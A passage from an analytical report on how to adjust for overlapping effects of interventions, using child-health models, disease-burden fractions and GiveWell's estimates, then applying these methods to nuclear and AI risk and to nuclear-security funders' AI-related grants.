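| Vaccine counted first, as in LiST | 30.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 62.9 |
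| Treatments counted first | 16.3 | 24.9 | 21.7 | 62.9 |

LiST counts prevention before treatment, since a child who never falls ill needs no treatment. But a government that has already decided to expand both treatments would gain only 16.3 from adding the vaccine, and should use that figure when deciding whether to buy it.

The model also adjusts for existing coverage. In the example, rehydration salts are 93% effective, and coverage rises from 25% to 50% of children. If no child had been receiving the salts, the extra coverage would prevent about 23% of deaths. Because a quarter of children already receive them, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, and saving the same number of lives prevents 30% of them. Because the salts do not work against every kind of diarrhoea, Winfrey and colleagues then multiply by 0.95 to get 28.8%.

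Some measures in LiST reduce deaths from several causes, much as a dual-risk measure reduces both nuclear and AI risk. Preventive zinc supplements, for example, reduce deaths from both diarrhoea and pneumonia. The model calculates the effect on each cause separately and adds the results. This doesn't double count, because each death in the model has only one cause. The model also deducts children who are saved as newborns but die before they are five. The survival formula similarly deducts futures that escape nuclear war but are then lost to AI.

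### Testing the model in Mozambique

The formula assumes that a measure works equally well on the deaths that other measures don't prevent. In the example with 100 deaths, 50 children would still die if both measures saved the same 50, and none would if each saved a different 50. The formula gives 25, halfway between these extremes, but the true number could be anywhere in that range. For instance, families who live far from a clinic may miss both measures, which would leave more than 25 deaths.

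Measures can also interfere with each other. According to GiveWell, Syme and colleagues found in 2022 that one indoor insecticide killed 77–78% of mosquitoes when used alone, but only 55–59% when combined with a newer type of treated net. The formula could not have predicted this, because its estimate for a combination is never lower than its estimate for either measure alone.

Ricca, Prosnitz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing estimates of child mortality reduction modelled in LiST*, tested the model on a project that the charity World Relief ran in 48 villages in Mozambique. They entered the project's changes in coverage for eight measures, such as treated nets and treatment for pneumonia, and used national and provincial surveys for most other measures. They compared the model's estimates with a separate survey in which 998 women described their pregnancies and any deaths among their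 children.

| Deaths per 1,000 live births | 2000–01, measured | 2003–04, measured (95% interval) | 2003–04, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before age five | 180 | 114 (75–153) | 110 |
| Before age one | 102 | 53 (25–81) | 67 |

The model estimated a 39% fall in deaths before age five, close to the measured 37%. It was less accurate for infant deaths, estimating a 34% fall against a measured 48%. Ricca and colleagues consider this reasonably accurate, and both estimates lie within the survey's margins of error. But those margins are wide enough to include any estimated fall in under-five deaths between about 15% and 58%, so a model with a much worse rule for overlap might also have produced an estimate within them. The project also had no comparison group, so the survey cannot show how much of the fall the health measures caused.

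### Why shares of blame can exceed 100%

Overlap also matters when researchers estimate how much of a disease each cause is responsible for. *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease* defines a risk factor's attributable fraction as the proportion of the disease that would not exist without that factor. Suppose 100 people die of heart disease, of whom 60 would have lived without high blood pressure and 50 would have lived without smoking. The fractions add up to 110%, but both are correct, because removing either cause would have prevented 30 of the same deaths, which count toward both fractions.

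*Estimating risk factor attributable burden* reports that the fractions for all the risk factors add up to almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease and 133% for lung cancer. It is a mistake to read these fractions as shares of a single total. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* instead proposes weights for combinations of causes, which sum to 100%. In the heart disease example, 30% of deaths would be attributed to blood pressure alone, 20% to smoking alone, 30% to the two together and 20% to other causes.

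A sum that is too high can also come from a bad baseline. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes two workplace hazards, one that doubles the cancer risk of 20% of people and another that triples the risk of a different 30%. The paper calculates that the first hazard accounts for 16.7% of cancers and the second for 37.5%. These add up to 54%, although removing both hazards would prevent only about 44% of cancers. The gap arises because the calculation for each hazard leaves the extra cancers caused by the other out of the total. Shared causes cannot explain it, since no one is exposed to both hazards. Measured against all the cancers, the fractions are 11% and 33%, which add up correctly.

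The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the harm from diseases and their causes, combines fractions with a formula like the one in LiST:

joint fraction = 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…

Each *P* is the attributable fraction of one risk factor. For blood pressure and smoking, the formula gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, the share of deaths that removing both would prevent.

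The study makes a further adjustment when one risk factor works through another. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* gives the example of fruit, which may protect people partly because it contains fibre. Combining the fractions for low fruit and low fibre intake without an adjustment would count the fibre's effect twice. *Low- and middle-income countries demonstrate rapid growth of type 2 diabetes* gives a version of the formula that first multiplies each risk factor's *P* by (1 − *M*) for every other factor it works through, where *M* is the share of its effect that passes through that other factor.

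Suppose low fruit intake accounts for 20% of deaths from a disease and low fibre intake for 15%, and half of fruit's effect comes from its fibre. The fraction for fruit falls to 10% in the joint calculation, so the two together account for 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%. Without the adjustment, the total would be 32%. Low fruit intake still accounts for 20% on its own, because eating more fruit would also bring the benefit of the fibre.

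### How overlap changed GiveWell's estimates

In late 2023 GiveWell searched for errors in its research on its four top charities. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) lists the failure to estimate overlap between programmes as a mistake. For example, vitamin A supplements and mass distribution of the antibiotic azithromycin can prevent some of the same child deaths. GiveWell first thought that ignoring this overlap made vitamin A look about 20% too cost-effective. It later put the figure at about 15% and adjusted its model.

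GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* describes a similar calculation for mosquito nets in Burkina Faso. Children eligible for a malaria vaccine accounted for about 60% of malaria deaths, and the vaccine would reach about 60% of those children and cut their mortality by 40%. The vaccine would therefore prevent about 14% of malaria deaths (60% × 60% × 40%) before the nets arrived. If the nets would otherwise have saved 500 lives, they would now save about 430, and each life saved would cost about 17% more.

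GiveWell makes such an adjustment when it expects another programme to reduce the problem by more than 10%. Programmes that prevent malaria deaths indirectly probably lower the cost-effectiveness of nets by about 5% each, and perhaps by as much as 20% together. GiveWell leaves out these effects because they are very uncertain and would do little to change how health programmes rank. But a threshold applied to one programme at a time can miss a large combined overlap, since four separate reductions of 5% lower the total by almost 19%.

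So far, overlap seems to have changed GiveWell's estimates more than its grants. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which explains a $96 million grant for nets in 2024, says that adjusting for vaccines and preventive medicine had relatively little effect on the estimated malaria burden. GiveWell judged the grant about 14 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, well above its threshold of eight. A further 15% reduction would have left it at about 12. Changing the baseline had a larger effect. GiveWell had assumed that only 5–10% of people would get nets without a campaign, and raising this to 25–30% for young children cut cost-effectiveness by 20–25%, though it didn't change any grant decisions.

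A single programme can also save the same child more than once. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024) considers a million young children who receive preventive malaria medicine for five years. The medicine prevents 2,500 deaths a year, which adds up to 12,500 over the five years. But if it saves the same frail children every year, the programme saves only 2,500 children, 80% fewer. GiveWell's best guess is about 11,100, because most malaria deaths occur in the first years of life and the children most at risk vary somewhat from year to year. This assumes a 20% overlap between years. With a 40% overlap, the total would be 22% below 12,500.

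### Applying these methods to nuclear and AI risk

LiST's method is easy to apply to the crisis hotline and the rule requiring human involvement in military AI decisions. Each measure alone would cut nuclear risk by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%. If the second measure removes a tenth of the risk left by the first, the risk falls to 1.62%, a reduction of 0.38 percentage points. The earlier example assumed more overlap, with a reduction of only 0.3 points. With complete overlap the reduction would be 0.2 points, and with none it would be 0.4. When effects are this small, the formula barely differs from simple addition, and an analyst who relied on it would miss most of the overlap assumed in the earlier example. Analysts also cannot survey future wars to find out which ones both policies would prevent, as health researchers can survey families to find out which children receive both a net and medicine.

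Evaluators can apply the adjustment for indirect effects to risk factors such as great-power war and poor communication, because one can work through the other. In the earlier model, ruling out great-power war would remove 75% of nuclear risk. Suppose that poor crisis communication accounts for 20%, and that four fifths of its effect comes from making such wars more likely. Adding the fractions gives 95%, but only 4% of the risk comes from poor communication by other routes, so the adjusted joint fraction is 1 − 0.96 × 0.25, or 76%. Perfect communication would add only one percentage point to the benefit of ruling out war. The four-fifths figure is invented, and nuclear history has too few cases to estimate the real share.

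Health models also need a baseline that stays valid long enough to be useful. LiST assumes that death rates change only when the coverage of health measures changes. This may be tolerable over a few years of a child health programme, but it would be a poor assumption for AI risk, where new systems can change both the danger and the value of a safety measure within months.

The largest gap is in the evidence about what each measure does. LiST combines data on how many children a measure reaches with data on how much it reduces their risk of death. Evaluators of a hotline can collect something like the first, such as how often and how quickly officials answer test calls, but they have no equivalent of a trial showing that answered calls prevent a given share of wars. They would also learn little by waiting to see whether a nuclear catastrophe happens. If the programme cuts the risk over some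 period from 2% to 1.8%, the chance of no catastrophe is 98.2% with the programme and 98% without it, so the absence of a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the programme worked.

Evaluators of measures against nuclear and AI risk can also count the same rescue more than once. Suppose a hotline keeps a dispute over Taiwan from becoming a war in each of five years. An evaluator who reported annually could claim one averted war each year, although the two countries might have fought only one war without the hotline. If the dispute then led to war in the sixth year, the hotline would have delayed that war by five years. The delay would still be valuable, especially if governments used the time to settle the dispute or make their AI systems safer, but the evaluator should credit the hotline with five years of peace rather than five prevented wars.

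## What nuclear funders have claimed about AI

Foundations that fund nuclear security have to choose grants without being able to run trials of hotlines or treaties. In their documents, they often cite AI as a reason to support nuclear work, but none of the funders discussed here has published an estimate of how much a nuclear grant lowers AI risk.

### A small field that lost its largest funder

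*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023) is a guide for donors from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. It estimates that philanthropists spent about $47 million a year on nuclear security before the recent cuts. The MacArthur Foundation gave around $15 million of that a year on average from 2014 to 2020. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after giving a final $30 million, which it expected to finish paying in 2023. According to Founders Pledge, its departure removed 32% of the field's philanthropic money and left about $30 million a year.

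Annual philanthropic funding for nuclear issues rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $27.2 million in 2021, according to *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a prediction market question that uses a database of peace and security grants. Ruhl gives $32.1 million for 2021 from the same database, perhaps because funders had reported more grants by then. Either way, the decline began before MacArthur announced its exit.

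Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reported that the largest share of the final grants made by then, $9.2 million, had gone to dialogue on nuclear issues. In the outlet's later article, *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that of the fields MacArthur was leaving, nuclear security was suffering most, partly because it had so few other funders.

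Founders Pledge had expected a shortfall of over $7 million even after a new funder, Longview Philanthropy, entered the field. Longview started its nuclear programme in December 2021 and planned to give up to $10 million at first, according to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. A year later it had no fixed budget and was looking for new donors. In the meantime, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable foundation had collapsed. One of the foundation's largest grants had been partly for nuclear grantmaking.

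Funding recovered somewhat in 2025. That April, Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and the Carnegie Corporation of New York launched a consortium with $10.2 million to give away over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Nearly 500 applicants responded to its first call for proposals. In January 2026 it awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, listed in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8% of that amount. The consortium held a second call in May 2026.

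Carnegie Corporation of New York announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations on the same day the consortium announced its awards (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). The two announcements add up to $13.6 million, but eight of Carnegie's grants, worth about $3 million, were its contributions to consortium projects, so the total was only about $10.7 million. One recipient, the mediation group Inter Mediate, appears in three places: the consortium lists $440,000, Carnegie lists the $400,000 it paid, and Founders Pledge lists the remaining $40,000.

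### AI as a reason to fund nuclear work

Nuclear funders have claimed that AI makes nuclear war more likely, that nuclear work also lowers AI risk, and that arms control offers skills and precedents for governing AI. Only a grant that lowers both nuclear and AI risk has the dual benefit this report considers.

Carnegie and Longview mostly argue that AI makes nuclear war more likely. James McKeon, a programme officer at Carnegie, lists emerging technologies and the speed of modern crises among the new paths to escalation. In October 2025 Carnegie gave $3.2 million to seven organisations to study how AI and other technologies affect nuclear risk (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). Longview's fund focuses particularly on the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons. It also supports a research project on AI in nuclear command and communications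 (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy*). The project is now in its second phase.

In the 80k After Hours interview *Christian Ruhl on why we're entering a new nuclear age*, Ruhl warns that faster weapons and decisions could compress a two-week crisis into two hours. He says that might leave no time for anyone to intervene as the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov did in 1962, when he helped stop a submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo.

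If AI does make nuclear war more likely, nuclear work becomes more valuable, but the extra value still comes from reducing nuclear risk. Suppose AI raises nuclear risk in the running example from 2% to 3%, and the crisis-communication programme still cuts it by a tenth. The programme then reduces nuclear risk by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.2. Its effect on the chance of losing control of AI stays the same.

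Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* makes the argument about skills and precedents, describing arms control as a source of "proven frameworks for managing emerging threats". "Proven" overstates the record, given that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired this year. Even good precedents reduce AI risk only if somebody uses them to govern AI. Aird's warning about overlooked alternatives, such as other ways to train AI specialists, applies here too.

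Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* comes closest to claiming a dual benefit. It calls cooperation between great powers a precondition for managing transformative technology successfully. Founders Pledge therefore funds unofficial talks between current, former and likely future officials of rival countries. It estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the United States.

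To quantify this argument, a funder would have to estimate how much a nuclear dialogue improves cooperation and how much that cooperation reduces AI risk. Suppose adequate cooperation would cut AI risk from 10% to 8%. The crisis-communication programme would then have to raise the chance of such cooperation by five percentage points to achieve its 0.1-point reduction in AI risk. That is a lot to expect from $10 million, and Founders Pledge has not published either estimate.

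Coefficient Giving has funded work on the overlap between nuclear and AI risk from its AI budget. Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* records a 2021 grant of $101,187 for a working group on military uses of AI. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability* lists another $365,361 for research on hypothetical scenarios, though the site marks its source check of that entry as failed.

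### Ruhl's guide to nuclear giving

Ruhl doubts that donors can rank nuclear measures by estimating each one's effect. Experts still disagree about basic questions, such as whether a promise not to use nuclear weapons first is desirable. The guide instead looks for "impact multipliers", features that make one grant more effective than another even if nobody can measure the absolute effect of either.

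One multiplier is the size of the war. If a terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war would kill a billion, preventing the war is 10,000 times as valuable, other things being equal. Damage may also grow faster than the number of weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people. A study Ruhl cites estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of similar size would kill 27 million people directly and could starve over 250 million more. Ruhl considers the climate science very uncertain, but notes that even half that number of famine deaths would be far more than 100 times the Hiroshima toll.

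A commenter on the podcast interview objects that very large wars are also much rarer, and argues from data on conventional wars that spending to address wars 1,000 times as deadly should be only about 0.0016% as large. But that figure compares exact death tolls, which wars don't have. If we compare wars that kill 100,000 to a million people with wars that kill 100 million to a billion, the same data imply about 1.6%. The commenter accepts that the damage from nuclear wars may grow much faster than the conventional-war data suggest.

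Another multiplier is influence over government budgets. In the early 1990s Carnegie and MacArthur funded research that helped persuade Congress to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Ruhl puts their spending at up to $10 million, compared with over $5 billion from the US government by 2005. If the foundations get 10% of the credit, each dollar they spent produced $50 of government spending, and each million dollars eliminated about 75 warheads. But the 10% is subjective, and the senators behind the law were already considering legislation.

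### Limiting a nuclear war after it starts

Ruhl also recommends strategies that other donors neglect, especially if they neglect them for bad reasons. The guide's main example is work "to the right of boom", which limits the damage after someone has used a nuclear weapon. This includes ending a war before it escalates, protecting civilians and preparing food supplies. Ruhl searched a grants database and found that such work received at most a thirtieth of philanthropic nuclear funding. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thought even that estimate was probably too high.

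Acton suggested a political explanation. People on the left may worry that studying limited nuclear war will help justify new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. A more serious objection is that preparing to survive a nuclear war could make one seem winnable and therefore more likely. Ruhl takes this objection seriously but replies that wars can also start by accident, and that donors should fund research on whether the objection is right.

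When Founders Pledge posted the guide on the EA Forum, a commenter called Vasco questioned the comparison of past spending. If there is a 0.1% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in a year, and the world would spend $1 trillion responding to it, expected spending on the response is $1 billion, about 60 times what the guide found philanthropists had spent on such work from 2012 to 2022. Ruhl agreed that spending after a catastrophe would probably be high. Vasco agreed that some planning can't be done in a hurry, which is a good reason to pay for it beforehand.

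Ruhl prefers measures that limit damage, which are less likely to reduce AI risk by much. A plan for ending a nuclear war, like a hotline that stops wars from escalating but doesn't prevent them, might save hundreds of millions of lives yet do almost nothing to reduce AI risk.

### A cost-effectiveness model with no row for AI

An appendix to the guide estimates the cost-effectiveness of doubling the $32.1 million that philanthropists spent on nuclear security in 2021. Ruhl takes the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe from public forecasts and assumes that doubling the money would reduce it by a relative 1%. Ruhl also assumes a world population of 9 billion and counts a war that kills between 10% and 95% of people as 900 million deaths, the bottom of that range. The appendix divides the cost by the expected number of lives saved and compares the result with charities that distribute mosquito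 nets or cash. It also calculates the smallest reduction in risk that would make the spending as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people.

Ruhl warns that the whole calculation depends on the subjective 1%, and that readers shouldn't take it literally. 80,000 Hours estimates a one-in-ten chance, by 2100, of a nuclear war that kills over a tenth of humanity, or about 0.14% a year. At that risk, a 1% cut would save around 12,500 expected lives a year at $2,600 each, which is cheaper than the $3,845 the guide gives for mosquito nets. If doubling the money cut the risk by only 0.5%, each life would cost about $5,100 and the nets would be the better buy.

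The model has no row for AI. Elsewhere in the guide, AI appears mainly as a possible cause of nuclear war. For example, an AI system that predicts surprise nuclear attacks might give false warnings because it would have no real examples to learn from. AI could also improve warning systems and give leaders more time to decide. Ruhl's questions for further research include how else nuclear and AI risk might interact.

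The guide examines one harmful effect on a different risk much more closely. Countries that gave up their nuclear weapons might build biological weapons to replace them, which could make the world more dangerous. An evaluator who credited nuclear disarmament with reducing AI risk would also have to subtract this harm.

Leaving AI out of the model could greatly change the estimated value of nuclear funding. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, roughly Ord's 10% per century. That is 9 million expected deaths a year, so a 0.14% relative cut in AI risk would save as many expected lives as the 1% cut in nuclear risk. Doubling nuclear funding would therefore be worth twice as much if it also cut AI risk by 0.14%, and nothing if it raised AI risk by that much. Pointing out that both risks involve great powers doesn't establish which effect, if either, the funding would have.

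### What individual grants were meant to do

Three recent grants address AI together with nuclear weapons or arms control. A fourth, to Inter Mediate, most closely resembles the crisis-communication programme but has no stated AI purpose.

| Recipient | Amount | Role of AI | Published estimate of effect on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | $400,000 | Teaching nuclear experts about AI | None |
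| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Adding advanced AI to negotiation training | None |
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Studying how AI agents could affect the end of a nuclear war | None |
| Inter Mediate | $440,000 | None stated | None |

Carnegie awarded the first of these grants in December 2025 for a two-year "AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator". According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's grant description, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year will take courses in Silicon Valley and do research with mentors. If Carnegie's grant covers the whole cost, the accelerator costs about $6,700 to $8,000 per person. Carnegie hopes the participants will help shape policies and agreements on AI and nuclear dangers. It could test whether the accelerator helps them do so by comparing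 their later work with that of similar applicants who narrowly missed a place, but the grant description mentions no evaluation.

Founders Pledge believes most arms control experts know little about the rapid progress of AI, so it gave $100,000 to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy. The money pays for new teaching material, a research group, policy briefings and a 2026 conference in Reykjavik. The grant would work by building skills and setting precedents. It could reduce AI risk without changing nuclear risk if the academy's graduates go on to negotiate AI agreements.

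The $400,000 grant on ending nuclear wars follows Ruhl's advice directly. Founders Pledge used Ruhl's research to develop the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The project also covers AI agents and AI-assisted negotiations, but its purpose is to stop a nuclear war from escalating. Because Founders Pledge helped design the project it funded, an outside review would be especially useful.

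In *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, Founders Pledge describes an earlier grant of $200,000 to Pacific Forum, a research institute, to resume the only US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues. It reports that the talks have kept communication open. This is useful evidence that the meetings happened, but it doesn't show that they changed any official's decisions.

Inter Mediate's grant is to strengthen crisis channels between four pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, including the United States and China. Neither Carnegie nor Founders Pledge claims that the grant will reduce AI risk. A donor could still argue that it will, but would have to supply the evidence.

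Founders Pledge's other grants suggest that it doesn't expect nuclear talks to substitute for AI talks. It thinks cooperation is essential for reducing both risks, but it has mostly funded separate measures for each. In 2025 it spent about $640,000 on dialogues mainly about AI and $290,000 on dialogues mainly about nuclear weapons. Some of the same officials may follow both, and trust built in one could help the other.

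### Whether the money would do more in AI safety

Critics argue that donors worried about AI should fund AI work directly. Grilo reached this conclusion for anyone whose main aim is to prevent extinction, and at least one large funder has moved in that direction. For years, the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided most of the money for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would receive far less because the fund was shifting its priorities towards AI safety.

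Supporters of nuclear work reply that it receives so little money that good projects go unfunded. The consortium's $68 million of promising proposals supports this, although the funders judged which were promising. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar became about 47% more valuable when MacArthur's exit cut philanthropic funding from $47 million to $32 million.

That calculation leaves out government spending. The US programme to secure Soviet weapons alone cost more than $5 billion over 14 years, an average of at least $360 million a year. If governments and foundations together spent $1 billion a year on interchangeable work, losing $15 million would make an extra dollar only 1.5% more valuable. Foundations can pay for things that governments find difficult, such as unofficial talks with a rival, so the increase is probably between the two estimates.

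Even a 47% increase in the value of nuclear work wouldn't change every donor's choice. When the running example counted only the long-run future, the nuclear effect made up about 4% of the programme's value, so the increase would barely affect that comparison. For a donor who cares mainly about people alive today, the gap between the two risks is much smaller, and neglectedness could determine the choice.

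In a 2025 funding appeal from ALLFED, co-founder Denkenberger argues that resilience work can compete with AI safety even if powerful AI arrives soon, because AI may cause catastrophes. The same emergency food plans could save people after a nuclear war or an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure. But they would help only if survivors were free to use them, and they would not stop an AI system from killing everyone or taking permanent control.
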